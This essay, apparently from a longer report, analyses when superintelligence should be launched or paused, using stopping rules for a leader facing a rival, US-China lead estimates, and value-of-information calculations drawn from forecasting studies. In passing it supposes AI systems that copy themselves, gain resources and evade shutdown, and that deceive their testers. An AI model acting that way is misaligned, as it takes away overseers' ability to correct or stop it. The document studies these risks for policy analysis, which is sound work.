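In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's model counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences. He guesses that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

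Bostrom answered a similar complaint by arguing that a patient can decide whether to have surgery and still benefit from someone else working out the odds. That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle what the calculation should include. If most people care more about their children's future or the survival of humanity than about living for centuries, a model of their interests should include those concerns. Bostrom considers people's concern for relatives, but argues that love for grandchildren, which favours waiting, roughly cancels out love for grandparents, which favours hurrying.

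### Counting future generations

Haggstrom also objects to leaving out people not yet born. He calls Bostrom's statement of this limit a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown the policy while still promoting it. Bostrom says he does not endorse this person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view, like a party in a "moral parliament" where several ethical theories share the decision. He also argues that governments act more as if they served existing citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

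A critic replied that governments also plan for nuclear waste that will last for centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This seems right, and the model's results change a great deal if future people get even a little weight. One reader recalculated it assuming that existing people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Existing people could still expect to live about 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

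At the other extreme, suppose that only humanity's survival matters. Waiting then has a cost only because something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, might destroy humanity first. Let b be the yearly chance of that. The launch should happen when the survival gained from further safety work equals the survival lost by waiting, so that s × P = b × (1 − P), or

P = b / (s + b)

This closely resembles the earlier rule, but uses the danger to humanity instead of the yearly death rate. It also follows the logic of a 2021 model by Binder that Bostrom cites. The table again assumes that AI risk falls by 10% a year.

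| What counts | Launch once risk is below | Start at 0.12% | Start at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life of existing people | 19% | Now | 8 months |
| Humanity's survival, other dangers 1% a year | 8.7% | Now | 8 years |
| Humanity's survival, other dangers 0.1% a year | 0.9% | Now | 29 years |
| Humanity's survival, other dangers 0.01% a year | 0.09% | 2 years | 51 years |

Choosing between the worried and sceptical forecasters' estimates changes the best launch date for superintelligence by eight months if only existing people count, but by 29 years if humanity's survival is what matters and the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year. P(doom) therefore matters much more to someone who cares about future generations. So does the risk of extinction from other causes, which is also contested. If that risk is 1% a year, even someone who cares only about humanity's survival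 should wait just eight years.

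## Pausing while a rival continues

Bostrom's models include the deaths that occur while everyone waits. Governments and companies at the front of the field usually give another reason not to wait: a rival would use the time to take the lead. Whether that reason is good enough depends on estimates of how much misalignment risk a pause would remove, how likely the leader is to lose its lead in each year of waiting, and how much worse the outcome would be if the rival led.

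### A stopping rule for the leader

A simple illustration combines the three. Let P be the chance that launching superintelligence now causes a catastrophe, and s the proportional rate at which safety research lowers that chance. Let q be the yearly chance that the rival takes the lead, and d the share of the future's value lost if it does. The risk of losing the lead then reduces expected value at a yearly rate of h = q × d. Assume for now that the rival would launch as soon as it took the lead, with the same risk as the current leader.

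Another year of pausing removes s × P of risk. It costs h × (1 − P), because who leads matters only if there is no catastrophe. The two are equal when

P = h / (s + h)

The leader should pause while the risk is above this level and launch once it falls below. (The rule ignores the deaths that occur during the wait, which would favour an earlier launch.)

Suppose risk falls by 10% a year (s is about 0.105) and the chance of losing the lead is 20% a year. If a rival-led outcome is worth 25% less, as in the 2024 simulation of a race with China, h is 0.05 and the threshold is about 32%. If it is worth only 5% less, h is 0.01 and the threshold is about 9%. Someone who puts misalignment risk at 20% should not pause in the first case but should pause for about eight years in the second.

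The rival has roughly an 80% chance of taking the lead during those eight years. The pause is still worthwhile in the second case, because the rival would benefit from the same safety research and little value would be lost if it led. On average, the pause raises the value of the future from 0.80 to about 0.83, where 1 is the value of a safe launch by the leader.

The table gives the threshold for other values, still assuming that risk falls by 10% a year. A 20% yearly chance of losing the lead means that the lead lasts five years on average.

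| Average time until the rival leads | Rival-led outcome 5% worse | 25% worse | 50% worse | As bad as catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2% | 11% | 19% | 32% |
| 5 years | 9% | 32% | 49% | 65% |
| 2 years | 19% | 54% | 70% | 83% |
| 1 year | 32% | 70% | 83% | 90% |

The worried forecasters' 20% falls in the middle of these thresholds, so their decision depends on both of the other estimates. The sceptics' 0.12% is below all the thresholds.

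The speed of safety research can matter more than either. If risk fell by 50% a year, the two thresholds in the example would drop to about 7% and 1.4%, and someone whose estimate is 20% should pause in both cases. If risk fell by only 1% a year, the thresholds would rise to 83% and 50%, and the same person should not pause in either case.

Someone can oppose a unilateral pause without holding all four beliefs that a defender of such pauses, in one online exchange, said an opponent must hold: that alignment is easy, and that foreign developers don't care about safety, would soon catch up, and would not slow down in response. In the 25% case, the rival is as careful as the leader and needs five years on average to catch up, yet a 20% risk still does not justify the pause.

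### How long the American lead is

An average of five years is optimistic for a country that stops completely, because most estimates put the American lead at well under a year. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November 2026, puts American companies six to nine months ahead, with about seven times China's computing power. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind. He added that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, a rival could be close behind in today's models but still unlikely to reach superintelligence first.

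Reports disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is narrowing. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record, though a percentage on a test does not convert directly into months. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes an American China specialist who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". But in late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers) might leave Chinese companies up to nine months behind.

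A six-month lead may last longer than six months if the leader pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's ideas. The follower slows down as it catches up with a paused leader because it has less left to absorb. In Gan's main example, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader and needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need 4.4 months.

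Setting aside the deaths during the delay, the lead can also be treated as a fixed number of months in which pausing does no harm. Until those months run out, h and the threshold are both zero, so anyone who thinks safety research reduces the risk at all should want to use them. P(doom) affects only how much the pause achieves. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, 12 months would cut a 20% risk to 18% and a 0.12% risk to 0.108%. With the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects just after AGI arrives, six months would cut a 20% risk to about 13%.

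Nobody knows how long a leader can pause before a rival overtakes it. Suppose a leader with a 20% risk extends its pause from 4.4 months to 12. This removes another 1.2 percentage points of risk if the leader does have 12 months, but the rival takes the lead if it has only 4.4. The extension is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead this way is below about 6% when a rival-led outcome is 25% worse, or below about 24% when it is 5% worse.

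A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's example, a leader at full speed devotes half of its computing power to making models more capable, and takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it devotes 0.85% instead, the same progress takes about 47 months, and the rival catches up only at the end. But Gan also finds that some domestic safety rules would raise the global risk while lowering the leader's own. These rules slow the leader late in development, when a rival that catches up would already have dangerous systems.

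Gan estimates that pausing alone would greatly reduce the global probability of catastrophe, from 80% if both countries race to 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months. A matching pause by the follower lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. These figures start from an illustrative 75% risk at full speed and assume that all danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower's system remains dangerous after that, the risk is 79% even when both countries pause for 24 months, compared with 7% under the original assumption. The case for pausing alone therefore depends heavily on whether a safe leader could protect everyone from a careless follower.

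Most proposed safety rules would use up much less of the lead than a pause would. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that current proposals add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round might add another 1%. Together, these would reduce the American advantage in computing power from 10 times to about 9.8 times. If the whole advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, the rules would shorten it by three to six days.

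At the rates in the first example, a six-day delay reduces expected value by about 0.07 percentage points. Someone who puts misalignment risk at 20% should accept the rules if they reduce that risk by as little as 0.4% in relative terms. Alexander contrasts the rules with a proposal to sell China more advanced chips, which would reduce the American advantage to about twice China's computing power. By the same conversion, the sales would shorten the American lead by at least eight months. His argument is persuasive about disclosure and testing requirements, but a long pause is a much larger demand and needs a separate defence.

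### If the rival is less careful

The rule so far gives both sides the same risk. Suppose instead that the rival ignores the leader's safety research and would launch with a fixed risk R. Losing the lead then costs (1 − P) − (1 − R) × (1 − d), and the threshold becomes

P = q × [1 − (1 − R) × (1 − d)] / (s + q)

Take the case in which a rival-led outcome is only 5% worse and both sides start at a 20% risk. The threshold rises from 9% to about 16%, and the best pause shrinks from eight years to a little over two. If the rival's risk is 27% or more, a leader at 20% should not pause at all. A modest difference in carefulness can therefore matter as much as a large difference in values. (The 25% figure already includes some of this effect, because the 2024 simulation gave China a higher risk of catastrophe. The value of survival alone was about 16% lower.)

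Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents evidence that Chinese companies are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. One DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures are mainly about misuse. A model that refuses malicious requests may still be misaligned, and the leader's advantage could be smaller in preventing misalignment than in resisting jailbreaks.

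Anthropic also expects a Chinese lead to do a lot of harm, since AI could automate surveillance and repression. It thinks the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they tightened export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. In its view, a close race would make companies release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. The argument for a longer lead is sound but incomplete, because the lead reduces misalignment risk only if its holder uses some of it for safety work, and Anthropic does not say how many months that should be. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would restrict.

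Other writers doubt that so much depends on who leads. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the US failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents. AI might likewise give one superpower an advantage over the other without letting it dictate the future. That would lower d, make pausing more attractive and weaken the reason for racing.

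### When the rival is ready to deploy

Economists have modelled a harsher situation, in which the rival deploys its system immediately if the other side waits. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of the catastrophe then has no effect on the decision whether to wait.

Suppose that deployment costs a country 1, a catastrophe does 100 in damage to each country, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the winner gains a prize worth V if it is. Deploying is worth 0.8 × V − 0.2 × 100 − 1, which is positive only if V exceeds 26.25. But if the country holds back, the rival deploys a system with the same risk, and the expected loss of 20 remains. Deploying is then better than holding back whenever 0.8 × V exceeds 1, which means V exceeds 1.25.

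When V is between 1.25 and 26.25, each country deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if no country had. Tan calls this the suicide region. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger, because if the loss from it is 200 instead of 100, the upper limit rises to 51.25 and the lower limit stays at 1.25.

Believing that the rival is less careful strengthens the incentive to deploy first. If the country thinks its own system is 80% safe and the rival's is 70% safe, going first avoids an expected loss of 10, which Tan calls the saviour premium. Since deployment costs only 1, the country should deploy even a worthless AI to stop the rival from going first. Each country can believe this about the other, and the more they fear a catastrophe, the sooner each will want to deploy.

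Tan's result is the extreme case of the stopping rule. As the expected time until the rival leads shrinks to zero, the threshold approaches 100%, and no realistic P(doom) justifies waiting. This applies to the last days of a very close race, not to a leader whose rival needs another year. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could let such a leader wait safely. The danger would return near the end, when a country that knew it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

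Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the prize for winning unchanged, and suggests sharing it. In the numerical example, if the loser could count on about 49% of the prize, neither country would want to deploy before doing so was in their joint interest.

### If the rival slows down too

A pause is much less risky if it persuades the rival to slow down. In the first example, where a rival-led outcome is 25% worse, someone who estimates the risk from AI at 20% should not pause if the yearly chance of losing the lead is also 20%. If the rival's slowdown cut that chance to 5%, the threshold for pausing would fall to 11%, and the same person should pause for about six years. If the rival will either stop completely or continue at full speed, the pause is worth starting when the rival has at least a 47% chance of stopping. A conditional pause requires a lower chance,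 because the leader can resume work once it sees that the rival has not stopped.

Evidence on how rivals respond to a pause is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps forward and safe development moved them one. Whether they chose unsafe development depended partly on what the opponent did and on fear of falling behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A leader's restraint might therefore make a rival less likely to race, but governments could behave differently from volunteers in a game.

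Roussel and colleagues also calculate when a country should pause even if its rival does not. In their winner-takes-all example, a leader with an 80% chance of winning if both sides race has a 47% chance if it pauses alone. Pausing is still the better choice if a catastrophe is at least 2.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. The weaker country, the follower, should pause while the leader races only if a catastrophe is at least about 15 times as bad, but if the leader pauses, 3.1 times is enough. If both consider a catastrophe ten times as bad, the leader should pause whatever the follower does, and the follower should then pause too.

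One argument, made on an online forum, is that the country that is behind should stop first, rather than the leader. If it is bound to lose, it is better off losing to a leader that has time to be careful, and once it has credibly stopped, the leader can pause without fear of being overtaken. Roussel and colleagues' follower has more to lose by stopping first, because its chance of winning would fall from 20% to about 5% if the leader kept racing. A follower might also keep going because second place is valuable, or because it considers the leader as bad as an AI takeover. By May 2026, the argument's author had largely abandoned it, doubting that AI would progress smoothly enough or that a short pause would do much to solve alignment.

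Many advocates of a halt are not asking any country to stop alone. Alexander quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty" that China would also sign. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the US and China begin by exchanging information about where major data centres are and what their AI systems can do. That would help each judge whether the other was close to something dangerous, which a leader needs to know before pausing.

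A close race is a good reason to seek a joint pause but a poor time to pause alone. Anthropic expects China to negotiate more productively if the US is far ahead, whereas Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that a close race is the best time for a truce. They imagine a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with half a mile left might reasonably run against someone with ten miles to go, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

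A joint pause would also become harder to maintain. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasted, the faster a follower that secretly resumed work could catch up. In the example, it would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. A 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, but monitoring has to become faster and more expensive as the pause continues. After about 19 months, it costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months.

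### Pauses by a single company

Companies face the same problem over shorter periods. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives an illustrative calculation for three companies. If they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule in their joint interest would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. One company following the rule alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

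In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord therefore does not slow the race, although the audits could still make each system safer.

In the same month, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Epoch AI found that it roughly tied with Anthropic's newest public model on general ability.

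OpenAI evidently stayed at the frontier after shelving the model, so h may be close to zero for a delay of this length. But OpenAI continued its research while it withheld the product. A company that stopped training new models would give its competitors a much better chance to overtake it.

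## What it would be worth to settle the dispute

The 20% and 0.12% estimates of existential catastrophe from AI come from an attempt to resolve the disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics to debate for eight weeks and to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two groups finished almost as far apart as they started. That failure matters to someone choosing a policy only if a better estimate would have changed their choice.

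### Eight weeks of argument

The project used a method called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their views. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group in which they summarised each other's position.

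The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' arguments therefore probably had even less effect than the medians suggest.

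Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the dispute, since in a final survey each group could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried position left out the first argument on the worried group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. This argument is the reverse of the sceptics' own main argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

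### Questions that might change minds

Participants and staff proposed about 250 informative events and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers used these answers to work out how likely each person would consider catastrophe if the event did not happen. The table gives group medians for six of the questions.

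| Event by 2030 | Chance (worried / sceptics) | Worried estimate if yes / no | Sceptical estimate if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
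| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The first question, about tests by METR or a similar organisation that checks AI models for dangerous abilities, would narrow the gap between the groups most. A typical pair of participants were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer should reduce that to about 21.5 on average, a 5% reduction. Most of the reduction comes from the possibility of a "no", which would make the worried group slightly less worried. A "yes" would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten, but the sceptics consider it very unlikely. They can't consistently think it likely, because someone whose estimate is 0.1%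 can see at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%.

Answering the question about alignment researchers would push the groups further apart, because the worried participants trust those researchers and would react strongly to either answer, while the median sceptic would ignore them. People can also agree that an event has happened and still disagree about what it means for the risk. Asked about world output growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

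Most of the questions run until 2030. The mathematics question appears to have its answer already, because the Riemann hypothesis, which was on the list of problems, was proved with AI in November 2026. A panel still has to decide whether AI found the key steps. The sceptics had thought a "yes" twice as likely as the worried group had. According to the forecasts in the table, a "yes" leaves the medians at 20% and 0.12%, the same as when the project ended.

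But people may not update as they predict. The worried participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them during the project because policymakers were paying attention. Their answers also changed with the time they spent. In a ten-minute forecast, their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe after two escalating AI disasters was 37%. After about an hour's work on nearly the same question, it was 17%, which was lower than their estimate if no such disasters happened. On biological risk, some forecasters did lower their estimates after AI failed to help novices in the laboratory trial.

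### Where the two groups agree

The groups disagreed much less about AI's abilities and about the distant future. Both gave around a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The worried group put the chance of AI doing severe harm within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being.

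The two groups differed over when such an outcome would happen. The worried group gave it a 35% chance before 2100 and only 4% in the nine centuries after that. The sceptics gave it a 7.6% chance before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% after that. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

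The disagreement also varied with the kind of harm.

| Outcome by 2100 | Worried | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |

Adding the first two rows gives a rough probability of extinction through misalignment. The worried group considers this 30 times as likely as extinction through misuse, whereas the sceptics consider the two equally likely. The sceptics are more pessimistic than the worried group about misuse that makes life much worse without killing everyone. The survey had no separate entry for concentrated power, so we can't tell from it whether opinion on that risk is just as divided.

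### Finding better questions

The institute also looked for informative events more systematically. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then named plausible events that would substantially change that estimate, with later events branching from earlier ones. The interviews produced 75 questions.

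Eight skilled forecasters rated a selection of these questions alongside the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best question from the interviews, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and people failing to respond effectively, provided 6.3% of the information that knowing for certain whether extinction will happen would provide, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

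Popular questions were mostly about AI's abilities, and relatively few were about alignment or actual harm. One of the most informative new questions is whether, by 2030, AI systems will take away basic freedoms on a large scale, for example by keeping 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. This question is closer to the risk of concentrated power than most forecasting questions are, though the answer could be "yes" without anyone gaining power. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), Metaculus invites the public to forecast four of the institute's indicators.

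The exact multiple is unreliable because there were only eight raters, most of them sceptical about AI risk. Still, asking people what would change their minds plausibly produces better questions than choosing popular ones.

Both projects measured "value of information" by how far an answer would shift someone's beliefs. A government or funder needs a different measure, because an answer can shift beliefs a lot without changing what anyone should do.

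### The value of perfect information

In decision theory, the value of perfect information is the difference between two results:

expected result of choosing after learning the truth − best expected result of choosing now

Suppose slowing AI development would halve misalignment risk but add 2 percentage points of equally bad risk from other sources, such as a rival taking the lead. The true misalignment risk is either 20% or 0.12%, and a planner considers the two equally likely.

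If the risk is 20%, slowing down removes 10 points and adds 2, a net gain of 8. If the risk is 0.12%, it removes 0.06 points and adds 2, a net loss of 1.94. The average is a gain of 3.03 points, so a planner who has to choose now should slow down. A planner who could learn the truth first would slow down only in the first case, gaining 8 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4. Learning the truth is therefore worth 4 − 3.03 = 0.97 points.

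That is large, nearly a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe, and it is the most any study of the risk could be worth for this decision. But the planner gains more than three times as much by slowing down without any research.

The value of settling the dispute depends on how unsure the planner is about the right choice. Let w be the probability that the true risk is 20%. Knowing the true risk is worth most, 1.56 points, when w is about 20%, where slowing down breaks even. It is worth 0.39 points if w is 80% and 0.40 if w is 5%, because the planner is then likely to choose correctly anyway.

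The cost of slowing down matters just as much. The table keeps the two risk estimates equally likely and changes only the cost.

| Risk added by slowing down | Best choice now | Gain from choosing now | Gain from knowing first | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | Slow down | 4.98 | 4.98 | 0 |
| 2 points | Slow down | 3.03 | 4.00 | 0.97 |
| 5 points | Slow down | 0.03 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
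| 8 points | Carry on | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 points | Carry on | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down is a mistake at 12 points even if misalignment risk is 20%, and it is right at 0.05 points even if the risk is only 0.12%. The camps disagree by the same factor of 167 in every row, but in the first and last rows paying to find out who is right would be pointless, because the answer would not change the decision.

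One participant in the adversarial collaboration argued similarly that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy. That is correct for any policy whose break-even probability is below 1%, but not for one that breaks even at 10%.

### When a good question does not help

The same test applies to the questions the two groups found. If slowing down means losing 2 points, it breaks even at a misalignment risk of 4%. Rosenberg and colleagues use two invented cases to show how informative a typical participant's best question was. Depending on the answer, a worried person at 25% would move to about 6% or 30%, and a sceptic at 1% would move to 3.4% or 0.4%. Whatever the answer, the worried person would stay above 4% and favour slowing down, while the sceptic would stay below 4% and oppose it, so neither question has any value for this decision.

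A planner who has not joined either camp might learn more from the METR tests. Suppose, as the groups themselves forecast, that the tests have a 25% chance of finding dangerous abilities by 2030 if the worried camp is right and a 1% chance if the sceptics are. Finding such abilities would then raise an undecided planner's probability that the worried camp is right from 50% to 96%, and not finding them would lower it to 43%. Both are above the 20% at which slowing down breaks even, so the planner should slow down whatever the tests find.

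If the planner initially gives the worried camp a 20% chance of being right, one answer raises that to 86% and the other lowers it to 16%, which are on opposite sides of the break-even point. Answering the question is then worth 0.34 points, compared with 1.55 for knowing the truth.

### Which estimates deserve research

By this reasoning, research on estimates close to a break-even point is worth more than research on the widest disagreements. The hypothetical merger of Western AI projects illustrates the difference. With the original inputs, the merger adds 1.1 points of risk overall, so the best choice without further research is to reject it. The next table shows the effect of making one input uncertain at a time while keeping its average the same.

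| What research could reveal | Possible values | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk | 20% or 0.12% | 0 |
| Misuse risk | 3.9% or 0.1% | 0 |
| Concentration risk | 9% or 1% | 0.45 points |
| Rise in concentration risk from the merger | 80% or 20% | 0.20 points |
| Cut in misalignment risk from the merger | 30% (a one-in-three chance) or none | 0.30 points |

The two values for misalignment are by far the furthest apart, but learning which is true would not change the decision, because even at 20% the merger would do slightly more harm than good. Research on concentration risk or on the merger's effects could reverse the decision.

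The values don't simply add up, though. If the merger's effect on misalignment is also uncertain, learning that effect together with the true misalignment risk is worth 0.65 points, more than twice as much as learning the effect alone. It would make sense to study the effect first, because if the merger turned out not to reduce misalignment risk at all, nobody would need to know the size of that risk to make this decision.

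For misuse, suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights when no similar model is available, and publishing would bring a benefit of $20 billion a year. Suppose also that the benefit needed to justify publishing is equally likely to be $14 billion a year, if AI gives attackers little help, or $80 billion, on the central estimate of the biological harm. On average, publishing would do more harm than good, so the company should hold the weights back. If it could first learn which figure was right, it would publish in the $14 billion case and gain $6 billion a year, so the knowledge is worth about $3 billion a year. A laboratory trial with novices would surely cost far less, though it might give only part of the answer.

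### Imperfect tests before a launch

Real evidence is never perfect. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a model of a developer that has built AGI but does not know how dangerous it is. The chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe is equally likely to start at 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work gradually lowers this risk, and the developer runs a test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to the risk at that moment.

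Safety work has reduced the average risk from 50% to 40% by the time of the first test. Under Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. Such tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at telling fairly safe ones apart. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, so even ten passes in a row would favour the lower figure by only about three to one.

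With tests, the developer need not fix a launch date in advance. Under the best policy, the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. This improves the expected outcome over the best fixed pause, but only slightly in percentage terms. Bostrom attributes the small gain partly to the infrequent and insensitive tests he assumed, and adds that real tests could also show researchers what to fix.

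He also stresses that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A developer that will launch regardless gains nothing from learning the risk. In the slowdown example, if the government had only an even chance of following the evidence, perfect knowledge would be worth 0.49 points instead of 0.97. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, which shows that test results can change a company's plans, at least when the delay is short.

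### Evidence that arrives too late

Information is also worth less if it may arrive too late to act on. Suppose the planner in the slowdown example could learn the truth by waiting, but might lose the option to slow down in the meantime. Slowing down now has an expected gain of 3.03 points, and waiting has an expected gain of 4 points if the option remains. Waiting is therefore worse if the chance of losing the option is more than 24%. If that chance is 10% a year, the planner should wait at most about two and a half years. The METR question closes at the end of 2030, four years away, so on these numbers it would be a mistake to wait for it even if the answer were certain to settle the dispute.

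*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* is more optimistic about forecasting. It argues that even modest gains in information, useful only for plans of one to five years, would save a massive number of lives in expectation. That may be true for a close decision that has not yet been made, but someone first has to identify one.

The objection is weaker when a policy is easy to reverse. The planner could slow down immediately and end the slowdown if the risk turned out to be 0.12%. If the answer came halfway through, and the losses from slowing down built up evenly, the planner would still get about half the value of knowing. This doesn't work for publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone.

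### Research that also lowers the risk

The calculations so far assume that research measures a danger without changing it, but safety research often does both. Bostrom points out that it can also make a system less likely to cause a catastrophe. For example, someone who discovers why a model deceives its testers may learn how to stop the deception.

Research that reduces the risk itself can be worth more than a better estimate. In the original example, slowing down leaves an average misalignment risk of 5.03%. Research that cut this remaining risk by 19% would be worth as much as perfect knowledge of which camp was right, even if the planner learned nothing about the dispute from it. If slowing down would add 12 points of risk, perfect knowledge is worth nothing, but research that reduced misalignment risk by a tenth would still remove one percentage point.

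## Changing one estimate or a whole worldview

People who change their minds about one AI risk usually change other estimates too. Someone who decides that alignment is harder than they thought will probably raise their risk estimate for every country and company that builds advanced AI. But the usual way to test a conclusion is to change one estimate and hold the rest fixed. This can give the opposite answer from changing related estimates together, as it does in the 2024 model of an AI race between the US and China.

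### Raising the risk for one country or for everyone

The model's author assumed a 10% chance of catastrophe if the US won, but personally believed the figure was about 55%. Changing only that estimate to 55% cuts the value of racing from 0.754 to 0.53. Ceding the race is still worth 0.72, which makes it clearly the better option.

But this combination of inputs is odd. An American winner now has a 55% chance of causing a catastrophe and a Chinese winner only 20%, even though the author expected China to be less careful. If the American figure is high because alignment is technically hard, alignment should be hard in China too.

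Raising the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 55% multiplies the odds by 11, from 1:9 to 11:9. The table compares raising the American risk alone with two ways of raising all four risks.

| | Original | Only US risk raised | All odds multiplied by 11 | All survival chances halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if the US wins | 10% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Risk if China wins a race | 20% | 20% | 73% | 60% |
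| Risk if China builds without a race | 15% | 15% | 66% | 58% |
| Risk from a joint project | 2% | 2% | 18% | 51% |
| Value of racing | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Value of ceding | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Chance of success a joint project needs | 13% | Any | 7% | 13% |

When all the odds rise by a factor of 11, racing is again better than ceding. Harder alignment makes both a Chinese-led and an American-led future more dangerous, so the US has little new reason to step aside. A joint project now needs a 7% chance of success to be worth seeking, down from 13%. The US loses about as much as before by giving up the race to seek one (0.04 instead of 0.03), but a successful project is now better than China building alone by 0.53 instead of 0.26.

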